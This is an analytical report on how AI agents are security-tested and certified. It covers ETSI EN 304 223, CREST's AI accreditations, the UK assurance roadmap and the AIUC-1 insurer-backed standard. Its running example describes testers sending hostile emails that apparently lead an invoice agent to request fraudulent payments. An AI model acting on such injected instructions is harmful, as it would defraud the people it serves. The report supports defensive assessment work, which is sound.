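An assessor cannot treat meeting EN 304 223 as proof that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance with an EU law only after the EU lists it in its Official Journal (Mueck, 2026, *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*). The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation (EVS, 2025, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*). ETSI's committee chair noted that ETSI had received no invitation to work on the standards requested for the Act (Cadzow, 2025, *A view from ETSI TC SAI*). ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as positioned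 to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions. A company could use the standard to prepare for the Act, but would still have to show compliance separately.

While they wait for TS 104 216, assessors can use methods from other ETSI documents. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes a report with measures of correctness, robustness and security, and a way to focus tests where the risk is highest. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) outlines an ETSI specification for automated, recurring assessment.

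### Rules for testing against an unsettled standard

The report should give the exact version, "ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1 (December 2025)", rather than "the ETSI AI standard", because the British code, the April specification and the December standard share much of their wording and a reader could easily confuse them.

Each finding should also refer to other frameworks that the client's customers use. If the payment service accepts a £5,000 request that no clerk has approved, the finding bears on EN 304 223's provision 5.1.2-6, which limits an AI system's permissions to what it needs. It is also an example of excessive agency on OWASP's list, and an assessor could link it to the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI has mapped its requirements to the AI Act, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's guidelines, which saves some of the work. These references help customers look up the finding in the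 framework they use, and they keep the report useful if the market settles on a different standard. They don't show that a system that passes one framework would pass another.

The assessor should report separately whether the system meets a provision and whether it resists attack. The results for the repaired invoice agent might look like this.

| Provision | Meets the provision? | Result of the attacks |
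|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling, 5.1.3-1.1 | No. The company connected a second mailbox without reviewing the risks | In one day, testers found no way to steal money through it |
| Testing, 5.2.5-1 | Yes. Testers attacked the repaired release before customers received it | The agent requested 11 fraudulent payments in 300 tries, and the payment service refused them all |
| Logging, 5.4.2-1 | Yes. The operator identified all 20 actions | Nobody noticed the attacks for a week |

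A single overall score would hide these differences. Provision 5.1.2-2 is harder to split in this way, because it requires developers and operators to design and build systems that withstand adversarial attacks. Under a strict reading, every agent built on a language model would fail, because prompt injection has no complete fix. But ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that AI systems will remain riskier than others despite their controls. A workable reading is that the whole system should prevent serious harm when the model is fooled, as the payment service does here.

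Assessors should record judgement calls like this one in an annex. Each entry gives the provision, the assessor's reading, the main alternative, and whether that alternative would change the result. For the logging provision, the entry might read: "We accepted 30 days of logs. An assessor who required 90 days would have failed the operator." A buyer with stricter needs can then reach a different conclusion without paying for another assessment.

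Finally, the contract should settle what happens when ETSI revises the standard or publishes TS 104 216. If ETSI changed "should" to "shall" in the provision on analysing logs, a company that never reads its logs would go from pass to fail although its system had not changed. The parties could agree that the old result stands under the old version for six months, and that the assessor then rechecks only the provisions that changed. They should also agree who pays, because an assessor that charges for every revision has a reason to exaggerate how much has changed.

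### Whether the assessment implies a consensus

Critics could object that a report with "EN 304 223" on its cover suggests that the field agrees on what a secure AI system is, when it doesn't. There is some basis for suggesting agreement. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for Britain's AI Standards Hub, Issy Hall of DSIT described the planned standard as a consensus baseline that would turn principles into clear, testable requirements. But DSIT received only 123 responses in 2024, and the respondents were judging principles such as "monitor the system's behaviour". It is much easier to agree that operators should monitor their systems than to agree that 30 days of logs are enough.

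National standards bodies approved the 72 provisions, so there is consensus about what companies should do, but not about how an assessor should check whether they have done it. Assessors who publish their criteria and judgement calls are open about this. If they waited for a settled method, customers would go on buying agents with no independent evidence or with whatever the vendor chose to show them.

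This reply works for a full report, but much less well for a badge on a vendor's website, where readers don't see the annex. Until TS 104 216 or an accredited scheme exists, assessors should refuse to issue badges for EN 304 223 and require vendors to link any claim to the complete report.

To measure how much assessors disagree, two firms could independently judge one system against the 49 provisions that contain requirements, using the same evidence. If they agreed on 44 (90%) and each passed about 90% of the provisions, their score on the chance-corrected scale used in the audit of three frameworks would be only about 0.43, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for EN 304 223. ETSI's committee could use the disputed provisions as a list of issues to settle in TS 104 216.

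## CREST and the UK roadmap: judging the firms that do the testing

EN 304 223 leaves so much to the assessor that a careless firm could pass almost anything, and a customer reading its report might never know. Customers therefore need a way to judge the firms themselves. The British government published a plan for this in September 2025 that starts with individual assessors, but CREST, which accredits security-testing firms, went ahead and opened two AI schemes for companies in the summer of 2026.

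### A market that buyers can't judge

The UK government's roadmap counts at least 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what companies produce minus the cost of what they buy in to produce it) in 2024. It also estimates that 161 assurance firms are based in the UK. The 524 probably include foreign companies and firms that sell assurance as a sideline.

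The government projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. The projection depends on removing barriers to AI adoption, so it has more to do with how many companies use AI than with how good the assessors are. Sue Daley of the trade association techUK gave a lower figure in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. She said the market could grow six-fold over the next decade if market barriers fall, which would make it worth about £6 billion, a third of the government's figure.

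The roadmap lists four barriers to a good third-party market, starting with quality. Officials found certificates of competence in AI assurance, but no organisation accredited by UKAS had issued any of them. They also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Buyers cannot easily tell which firms use these metrics.

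Skills are the second barrier. Someone testing the invoice agent alone would need to find a missing permission check in the payment service, write emails that mislead a language model, and work out what to conclude from 300 failed attempts. Few people can do all three. Government research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Britain's occupational standards cover the individual skills but not the combination that an AI auditor needs.

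The third problem is access to information. Clients guard commercial secrets, and they may also lack an organised record of how their system works. Shared guidelines could settle in advance what an assessor may ask for. Secure environments could also let an assessor examine a system without exposing the client's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

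The last barrier is limited innovation in testing. Assessors see little of how developers build the newest systems, so they struggle to invent tests for them, and investors have weak incentives to fund the research.

### Certifying people, certifying methods or accrediting firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality. The table applies them to the firm that tested the invoice agent.

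| Route | What an outsider would check | Main drawback, according to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Whether each tester has the right skills | Training courses and qualifications barely exist yet |
| Certify processes | Whether the firm's way of measuring attack success rates is sound | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
| Accredit firms | Whether the company is competent, impartial and consistent | Too few standards to judge such varied firms against |

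Officials chose to focus on people first, mainly because they thought the market was too immature for the other two options. They expected certified staff to help good firms stand out, and BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. But they thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession with its own professional body. They planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, then develop a certificate or register, probably for AI auditors before other assessors.

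The government argues against certifying processes partly because assessors adapt their work to each client, so one job may combine several methods in an unusual way. A certificate could also suggest a consensus about best practice that doesn't exist yet. The government also cites the cost and delay of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense.

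The government also calls certification "a static process" that makes it harder for firms to change their methods as best practice improves. If approval took as long as it does under Common Criteria, a firm that revised its prompt-injection tests every three months would have changed them two to four times before it was first certified. It would then have to choose between the certified tests and its current ones.

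Certificates for individual testers go out of date, as certificates for firms do. Someone who passed an exam in early 2025 may never have attacked an agent that keeps notes on its suppliers. Certified testers can, however, use a new attack as soon as they learn it, without anyone's approval. A certifier could give firms the same freedom by certifying how they keep their tests current instead of the tests themselves. The certifier might require a firm to review its attacks every quarter, record what it changed and explain why.

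Certifying individual testers also leaves out much of what makes a test good. A qualified tester can't do much if her employer allows two days for a job that needs ten, or removes her most serious finding from the report to please the client.

Some certificates for individuals already exist. CompTIA (2026), an American training and certification company, launched an AI security certificate called SecAI+ this year. In August the US accreditation body ANAB confirmed that SecAI+ meets ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for certifying people. It covers securing AI systems, spotting attacks that use AI, managing risk, governance and using AI security tools. It may be a good general qualification, but an employer couldn't assume that a holder can break into an agent.

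### CREST's two AI schemes

The government uses "accreditation" to mean accreditation by UKAS, while CREST uses the word for its own assessment of security firms, which pay it an annual membership fee. CREST's two AI schemes have similar names but cover different things.

The first, which opened on 28 July 2026, is about how testers use AI in their own work. Simpson (2026), who announced it for CREST, describes two additions to CREST's existing standards. Domain 7 covers how a firm governs its use of AI and how open it is about that use, and Annex B covers the use of AI in penetration tests. The penetration testing module is optional, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, so a firm can remain an ordinary member without it.

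Suppose the invoice testers had used a language model to read the agent's source code and draft the report. The client would want to know whether they had pasted its customers' supplier lists into another company's chatbot, and whether a person had checked each finding. CREST surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, which copies the methods of a particular attacker and is common in finance. According to Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026), 92% of them thought that sending client information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval, but only 62% thought that letting AI run tests autonomously requires it.

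Few providers seem to allow autonomous testing, and none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question did. This caution makes tests less realistic, because a simulated attack that waits for human approval at each step gives defenders more time than a real one would. CREST recommends that testers document such changes to a test and consider how they affect the conclusions.

By early September, about five weeks after the scheme opened, ten firms had earned the July accreditation, including ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC and Packetlabs, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They make up roughly 1% of CREST's membership. The speed could mean that the requirements are light, or that the firms had prepared well, since more than 50 members had already started the process by launch day.

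The second scheme, Security Testing of AI, opened on 25 August and assesses whether a firm can test a client's AI system. Tarre lists what CREST assesses, and each item has an example question beside it that might come up in the invoice engagement.

| What CREST assesses | Example question for the invoice testers |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise and practitioner competence | Have these two people attacked an agent with memory and tools before? |
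| Testing method | Why did you choose 300 tries and these four scenarios? |
| Identifying risks specific to AI | How did you find every route by which a stranger's text could reach the model? |
| Tooling | Did the program that sent the emails also clear the agent's memory between tries? |
| Governance and quality control | Who checked the AI judge's labels before the report went out? |
| Evidence for conclusions | Could another tester rescore the replies from your records? |

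The questions are invented because CREST doesn't seem to have published the text of the standard. Buyers can't see, for example, how much adaptive testing it expects or whether a firm could pass without understanding the statistics. As of early December, no firm appears to have earned the accreditation. Tim Reed, technical director of Sentrium Security, has said his company intends to apply.

A firm that now advertises itself as "CREST-accredited for AI" has probably shown only that it uses AI responsibly. CREST may never have checked whether the firm can test an invoice agent, so a buyer should ask which accreditation it holds.

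CREST also accepts applications from non-members, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This requirement makes sense for AI agents, since attackers can often get in through ordinary security flaws. It could also exclude small specialist teams that are very good at misleading language models but have never tested a network. Clients who need both skills may have to hire two firms, only one of them accredited.

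CREST developed the August standard with its AI Working Group, which draws on the firms that will be assessed against it. These firms know the work well, and their involvement probably helps explain why CREST moved faster than the government. They also have an interest in requirements they can already meet.

### What accreditation proves

Accreditation shows that a firm had suitable people, methods and controls when CREST assessed it, but not that a particular test found the client's weaknesses.

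Suppose an agent has three serious weaknesses, and that accredited firms find each one 80% of the time and other firms 50% of the time, with each find independent of the others. An accredited firm would find all three in about half of its tests (0.8³), and an unaccredited firm in about one in eight (0.5³). The buyer is right to prefer the accredited firm, but would be wrong about half the time to assume its report lists every serious weakness.

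Those rates are made up, and nobody seems to have published real ones. CREST could estimate them by building an agent with 20 known weaknesses and asking each applicant to test it. Quality schemes for medical laboratories similarly send out samples whose contents the organisers already know. A firm that found 16 of the 20 might have a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the exercise couldn't separate good firms from excellent ones, but it would expose a firm that found only five. Applicants would probably also send their best testers, and clients can't count on getting the same people.

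Staff turnover creates a similar problem. An accredited firm with 40 testers may have only two who understand AI agents, and they may be busy or may have left by the time the invoice company calls. To address this, CREST requires qualified staff to sign off the work. According to its membership guidance, this makes individual testers put their names to the quality of a test. A client can also name the testers in the contract.

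### Renewal and complaints

According to CREST's *Renewing Membership*, companies must renew every year, supply supporting documents and sign the code of conduct again. CREST reviews the documents and reserves the right to inspect companies on site. According to its guidance on accreditations, the annual renewal also includes periodic reassessment. This partly addresses the problem of static testing methods, because a firm that never changed its methods would eventually have to defend them. How well it works depends largely on how often CREST inspects firms and how closely it reads their documents.

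CREST can also act between renewals. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine that the AI accreditation, unlike a voluntary agreement, is covered by CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes. According to CREST's *Complaints Process Company v8.0* (2022), member companies sign an enforceable code of conduct and agree to give CREST the information it needs to investigate on a client's behalf. *Complaints Process Company v13* (2026) covers several kinds of security work, including penetration testing, and any others that CREST decides to add.

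The threat of losing accreditation should discourage obvious negligence. But a complaint requires somebody who knows the test was bad and wants to report it. A client usually learns about a missed weakness only when an attacker or a second tester finds it, and even then the firm can often truthfully reply that no test finds everything.

A complaints process is even less likely to catch a testing firm that is too lenient. If the invoice company wanted a clean report to show its customers and got one, it has no reason to complain. The report misled those customers, but they didn't hire the testers, and the arrangement CREST described in 2022 was for clients.

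### An older scheme that judges firms and people

The CHECK scheme, run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), already combines two of the government's routes. It approves penetration testing companies, and NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) also sets requirements for the individual testers, the method and the report.

Every member of a CHECK team must hold a professional title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that the roadmap presents as a model for AI assurance. Leaders need a higher title than other members. The NCSC switched from approved exams to these titles in November 2024. Each test has one named leader, who answers for the team's conduct and signs off the report. These rules prevent a firm from winning a contract on the strength of its experts and then sending someone unqualified.

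Two rules in the standard would be especially useful for AI. If a customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable its system is, the testing company must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The report would then show, for example, that a customer chose to have only the model tested and not the payment service behind it.

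The second rule requires firms to get the contractual right to give the NCSC a copy of each report. The NCSC can then judge a firm by its work and send feedback without waiting for a complaint, which would help it catch lenient testers. Most commercial clients would dislike sending a list of their weaknesses to an outside body, so CREST could instead ask for a few reports each year with the clients' names removed.

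The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard every autumn and publishes the result the following February. So a scheme can set detailed requirements and still update them every year, although prompt injection techniques can change faster than that.

### What became of the roadmap

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after publishing the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. In its first year, the group is supposed to produce the code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from clients.

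techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the association says it will connect the companies that build assurance tools with the buyers who deploy AI. This should make the results more practical, especially the map of information needs, because clients can explain what they find hard to share. It also gives companies that may face an assessor some influence over what the assessor can ask to see.

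The money has been slower to reach assessors. The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund that would open for applications in spring 2026. In January DSIT gave notice of a £10.5 million contract, excluding VAT, for a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies awarding the contract without competition on the grounds that no reasonable alternative supplier existed. The contract runs until March 2030.

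The laboratory (NPL) calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million. If so, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. The advance programme for techUK's *One year on* (2026), a late-September event, still described the fund as about to open for applications.

The centre could be worth the money. Part of its job is to help companies develop and check new assurance tools, and a national measurement laboratory is well placed to study questions such as how to compare two attack success rates. But a young testing firm that hoped for a grant may have to work with the centre instead.

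Six weeks after the consortium's launch, the UK government merged DSIT, the department behind the roadmap, into a new business department. Andy Burnham made the change after replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept the job and now attends Cabinet. Narayan had backed the consortium at its launch, which probably helped it survive.

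Critics expected delays. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes the former government adviser Matt Clifford, who called the merger "a big mistake". It also cites the Institute for Government's estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront, more than the entire assurance fund.

The policy still seems to have continued. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published in December, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", though techUK is a delivery partner and has an interest in saying so. In September it had described all three of the consortium's products as works in progress, and none seems to have appeared since. The consortium's initial term ends in June 2027, and nobody can yet earn a certificate through the route that the government put first.

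## AIUC-1: a private standard revised every quarter

The British government decided against certifying test methods partly because a certified method is slow to change. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is trying to avoid that problem with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it revises every three months. AIUC owns the text, so it can make changes without the national ballots that slowed ISO/IEC 27090.

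AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to build insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents together. That combination is the most unusual feature of AIUC-1 and attracts most of the criticism.

### What the certificate covers

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the 51 requirements in the 15 July 2026 release. AIUC sent the response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The requirements fall into six areas, shown here with examples for the invoice agent.

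| Area | Requirements | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | One customer's supplier prices never appear in another customer's replies |
| Security | 10 | Outside testers attack the agent with hostile emails |
| Safety | 12 | The agent refuses to give a supplier legal advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent doesn't invent purchase orders or exceed its payment authority |
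| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any switch to a new language model |
| Society | 2 | Nobody can use the agent to plan a cyberattack |

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of how the agent behaves. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, misuse of tools, and other risks on the company's list. Testers must repeat them at least every three months. Many of the other requirements call for a policy, a log or a safeguard, and at least five are optional.

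Under each requirement, AIUC lists what a company should do and what it may do. For tools, a company should cap transactions and may require human approval for sensitive actions. So the invoice company could probably drop the clerk's approval and keep its certificate, as long as it still capped payments.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman. The client and the assessors first decide which agent to certify. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards, help the client close them, and then attack the agent to test it. The auditor then judges the evidence against the standard. The audit firm Sensiba (2026) says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.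 The client renews it every year, and AIUC retests the agent each quarter in between.

This audit examines the product more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. An auditor who read the invoice agent's code could see that the £2,000 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, provided the payment service was in scope. But the July requirements set no maximum attack success rate, so a buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate.

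### What the revisions have changed

The first revision of 2026 merged a requirement on approving system changes into one on accountability, and a requirement on transparency reports into one on system documentation. It also clarified other requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing. Voice agents needed their own rules because, for example, a caller can't see an on-screen notice that the agent is an AI.

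The July text also has requirements on leaked passwords and on insecure code written by agents. Each is listed last in its area, which suggests that AIUC added it later. Both matter more now that agents write so much software.

Frequent revision hasn't kept every detail current. The July text still gives NIST's 2023 attack taxonomy as its example for planning adversarial tests, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025 and AIUC cites that edition elsewhere in the same submission. The tests may well be newer than the reference.

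In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2, which the AICPA is responsible for, is a widely used type of audit report on how a company protects its customers' data. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). "First" and "comprehensive" are sales language, but the partnership could bring AIUC-1 to thousands of companies that already buy SOC 2 reports.

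The two halves of the offering will become outdated at different rates. Later the same month, the AICPA opened a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The comment period alone lasts about 11 weeks, almost as long as AIUC's revision cycle. Outsiders get more time to object to the SOC 2 draft, but AIUC can respond sooner to a new kind of agent.

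### How long a new attack takes to reach a certificate

If someone publishes a new way to make agents pay false invoices, an agent's certificate doesn't reflect the attack until AIUC adds it to the standard and retests the agent against it.

If a new attack appears at a random moment, the average wait for the next revision is half the revision interval. If retests don't follow the revision calendar, the agent's next retest comes, on average, half a retest interval after that. With *R* for the revision interval and *T* for the retest interval, the total wait averages (*R* + *T*) ÷ 2 and is at most *R* + *T*. When both intervals are 13 weeks, the average is 13 weeks and the maximum is 26. The wait would exceed 20 weeks for about 11% of new attacks.

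| Revision | Retest | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Yearly | 52 weeks | 104 weeks |
| Quarterly | Yearly | 32.5 weeks | 65 weeks |
| Quarterly | Quarterly | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Weekly | Quarterly | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Weekly | Weekly | 1 week | 2 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that AIUC includes every new attack in the next revision. If it stopped accepting changes four weeks before publishing each revision, every wait would be four weeks longer. The client also needs time to repair the agent.

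AIUC can shorten the wait by updating its test attacks separately from the standard. The July version already requires tests for prompt injection, so AIUC could add a newly worded injection to its collection the same week, which would cut the wait from 13 weeks to about seven. Only a new kind of threat, such as voice attacks when the standard was written for text input, has to wait for a revision.

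The mean wait also depends on whether AIUC retests before or after a revision. If it retested each agent one week after a revision, the mean wait would be 7.5 weeks. If it retested one week before, the mean would be 18.5 weeks, because each new attack would miss that retest and wait almost another quarter for the next. But testing every agent just after a revision would give AIUC four very busy weeks a year.

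Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. For a buyer who relies on the certificate alone, the mean wait is 32.5 weeks (the table's second row).

### An agent that changes every week

Quarterly tests can also miss changes in the agent itself. If the invoice company releases an update every week, the outside tests cover only one release in 13. On average, customers are using an agent that has changed six times since its last test.

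Suppose each update has a 2% chance of opening a serious hole that stays open until the next retest. The agent would have such a hole about 11% of the time with quarterly retests and about 37% of the time with yearly ones. The 2% is invented, but the comparison shows why a fixed retest schedule suits a slowly changing product better than an agent.

AIUC-1 relies partly on the client company to handle updates. The company must decide which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a different guardrail, or anything that moves its own test scores by about 10%, and test those changes before release. These tests are first-party evidence, and they can miss unannounced updates by the model's supplier.

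AIUC recommended to the FSB that banks reassess their AI after certain changes, including a new model version, changed instructions, an extra tool, a higher transaction limit or a change in the threats. This is stricter than the July text of AIUC-1, which sets outside tests by date. Requiring outside retests after the same changes would clearly improve AIUC-1, though it would be expensive for clients that update weekly.

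### One company in most of the roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents by attacking them, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. A company with all these roles earns more if more agents pass. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February, and Sensiba gained full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. National accreditation bodies also observe audits, but they don't sell certificates for the standard being audited. BSI, which also offers the AIUC-1 audit, holds accreditation from three national bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That accreditation is some evidence of BSI's general competence, but it doesn't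 cover AIUC-1.

AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them. This makes commercial sense and probably makes the agents safer, but AIUC then partly assesses its own advice. For example, if its staff told the invoice company to put its spending limit in the agent's instructions, AIUC would later have to report that its own advice was bad. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from consulting on those systems for this reason.

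The client can also affect the result by choosing the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, where auditors who promise a fast and easy report have damaged trust in the reports. The client also decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A company with a harmless scheduling agent and a risky payment agent could certify the first and advertise itself as certified. Sigman says companies usually start with their riskiest agent, but the July requirements don't oblige them to. AIUC offered the FSB a definition of an AI agent, so it could easily add one to its own standard.

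Some of the companies involved have more than one role. Fieldguide (2026) sells software that auditors use, including for AIUC-1 audits, and holds an AIUC-1 certificate for its own agents. KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, has also had an AI product certified. Neither arrangement is improper, and companies that use a standard often understand it best, but the number of companies with a stake in AIUC-1's reputation is growing faster than the pool of potential outside critics.

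AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It told the FSB that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence. AIUC is less careful in its marketing. In Fieldguide's announcement two months earlier, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, who also contributed to the FSB submission, said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

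### Whether insurance keeps the tests honest

AIUC's founders reply that an insurer loses money when it certifies unsafe agents. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, whose clients paid them to rate bonds and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies didn't have to cover investors' losses. AIUC would suffer when its certified agents failed, so it has a reason to be strict that the agencies lacked.

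Fire insurers had a similar incentive in the 1890s. Faulty wiring was costing them money, so they helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. They needed accurate tests to decide what they could safely cover. However, the laboratory was a separate organisation and didn't sell policies.

AIUC's insurance covers losses from invented facts, leaked data, harmful output and faulty tool actions, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers. Safer systems get better terms, and riskier ones must be fixed before they can be insured. In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*, a web page about insuring AI agents in Europe.

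Whether the incentive is strong enough depends on the size of the policies and on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC earns £30,000 a year from a client, and a lenient test raises the yearly chance of a £1 million claim from 1% to 2%. Leniency then costs £10,000 a year in expected claims, less than the £30,000 AIUC would lose if a strict test drove the client away. With a £10 million policy, leniency would cost £100,000 a year, more than AIUC would lose by being strict.

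Underwriting firms often arrange policies on behalf of larger insurers, who pay most of each claim. If AIUC paid only 10%, leniency on the £10 million policy would cost it £10,000, and its incentive to test strictly would be weak again. The larger insurer would then have the strongest reason to check AIUC's tests. AIUC should therefore publish its share of the losses, which its FSB submission doesn't give. Insurance gives AIUC no incentive to be strict with clients who get certified but don't buy it.

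An insurer can also protect itself without improving the tests, by raising premiums, lowering the maximum payout or excluding prompt injection from the policy. And it pays only valid claims, so it might lose little if an agent leaked thousands of people's addresses and nobody could prove harm.

### What claims data would test the reply

The most direct test would compare yearly claims from certified agents with claims from similar uncertified ones. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a claim each year, the test would need about 2,300 agents in each group, by the calculation used earlier for AI firewalls. There are probably far fewer certified agents than that. If AIUC mostly insures agents it has certified, it also can't supply the comparison group, so other insurers would have to share their data.

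Other comparisons are possible within AIUC's own records.

- Did agents that did badly in the first round of tests have more claims later, even after repairs? If so, the tests measure something real.
- How many claims came from parts of the product outside the certificate's scope? A large share would support the criticism that clients choose what to certify.
- How many claims involved an attack that AIUC had already tested for, and how many involved one it had missed?
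- After each large claim, did AIUC change the standard, the tests or only the price of the policy?

AIUC could answer these questions with anonymised totals, though it may take several years to collect enough claims. In the meantime, another sign would be whether insurers with no financial tie to AIUC give discounts for its certificate, since they would be risking their own money on its accuracy.

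### ETSI's public method for continuous assessment

In January 2026, ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing-based conformity assessment of AI systems. The assessor or the company turns each requirement into something a program can measure, sets a limit, and collects evidence from the system automatically. The checks run again on a schedule or when the system changes.

One requirement for the invoice agent might be that no payment over £2,000 goes through without a clerk's approval. A program could send 50 forged requests to a test copy of the payment service every night and report any that succeed. Another could send the agent 300 hostile emails at each weekly release and count the payments it requests.

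Automated limits are easy to set for the payment service, which should refuse every request. They are harder to set for the agent because its results vary by chance. Suppose the agent requests a fraudulent payment in 4% of tries, and the program raises an alarm at 19 or more such requests in 300 tries (just over 6%). An unchanged agent would set off the alarm in about 3.5% of weekly runs, or nearly twice a year. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger repeat test before anyone suspends a certificate.

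ETSI's TS 104 008 is a public document that any assessor can use, and ETSI doesn't sell tests or insurance. The document describes how to organise repeated checks but doesn't supply a current set of attacks, so a company could run the same outdated test emails every night for a year. AIUC provides the attacks and people to run them, but clients have to trust its choice of attacks.

Continuous checks also tend to be first-party evidence, because the company runs them on its own servers. An independent assessor could make them more useful to buyers by choosing the attacks, confirming that they run against the current release, and receiving the results directly. The assessor would still need to attack the agent by hand occasionally.

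### What it costs to keep a method current

Scheduled revision makes AIUC-1's authors review the text even when nobody has complained, but it takes time for both them and their clients. If a vendor needs ten working days to study and implement each revision, a quarterly schedule takes 40 days a year. Certificates also become harder to compare, because agents certified in January and July were certified against different versions. Buyers should ask which edition a certificate covers, and AIUC could print it on the certificate.

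If every change triggered a full retest at £10,000, an agent that changes weekly would cost £520,000 a year to retest, compared with £40,000 for quarterly tests. AIUC told the FSB that a targeted test is usually enough if the company can show which parts the change didn't affect. A company can do this for a new login page, but rarely for a new language model, which can affect every reply. The client also has a financial reason to call a change minor, so the contract should specify in advance which changes trigger a retest.

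Testers can learn from incident feeds which attacks are hurting people. AIUC proposed to the FSB that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses in the same way, including the source of the failure, how long it took to detect and which control limited the loss. An insurer is well placed to run such a feed because clients have to explain what happened when they make a claim. But companies hide incidents, and AIUC has a commercial reason not to share what it learns with competitors. Any feed also needs safeguards for customers' data and legal advice, and it can include only attacks that somebody has already noticed.

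With expiry dates, old evidence stops counting without anyone having to withdraw it. A test result could lapse after 90 days, or as soon as the company changes the model. This is easy to administer, but a secure agent might lose its certificate because the assessor was fully booked. Small vendors would find it harder to book tests on time. Assessors would also earn a steady income from renewals, which gives them an interest in short expiry periods.

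Shared libraries of attacks let every assessor use what any one of them discovers. If ten firms each found 20 attacks a quarter with no overlap, each could test with 200 instead of 20. Somebody has to pay to check and label the entries, and firms that are good at finding attacks may not want to give them away. Vendors can also train on a shared set, as they can on published tests of AI firewalls, and criminals who got hold of it could use the attacks themselves.

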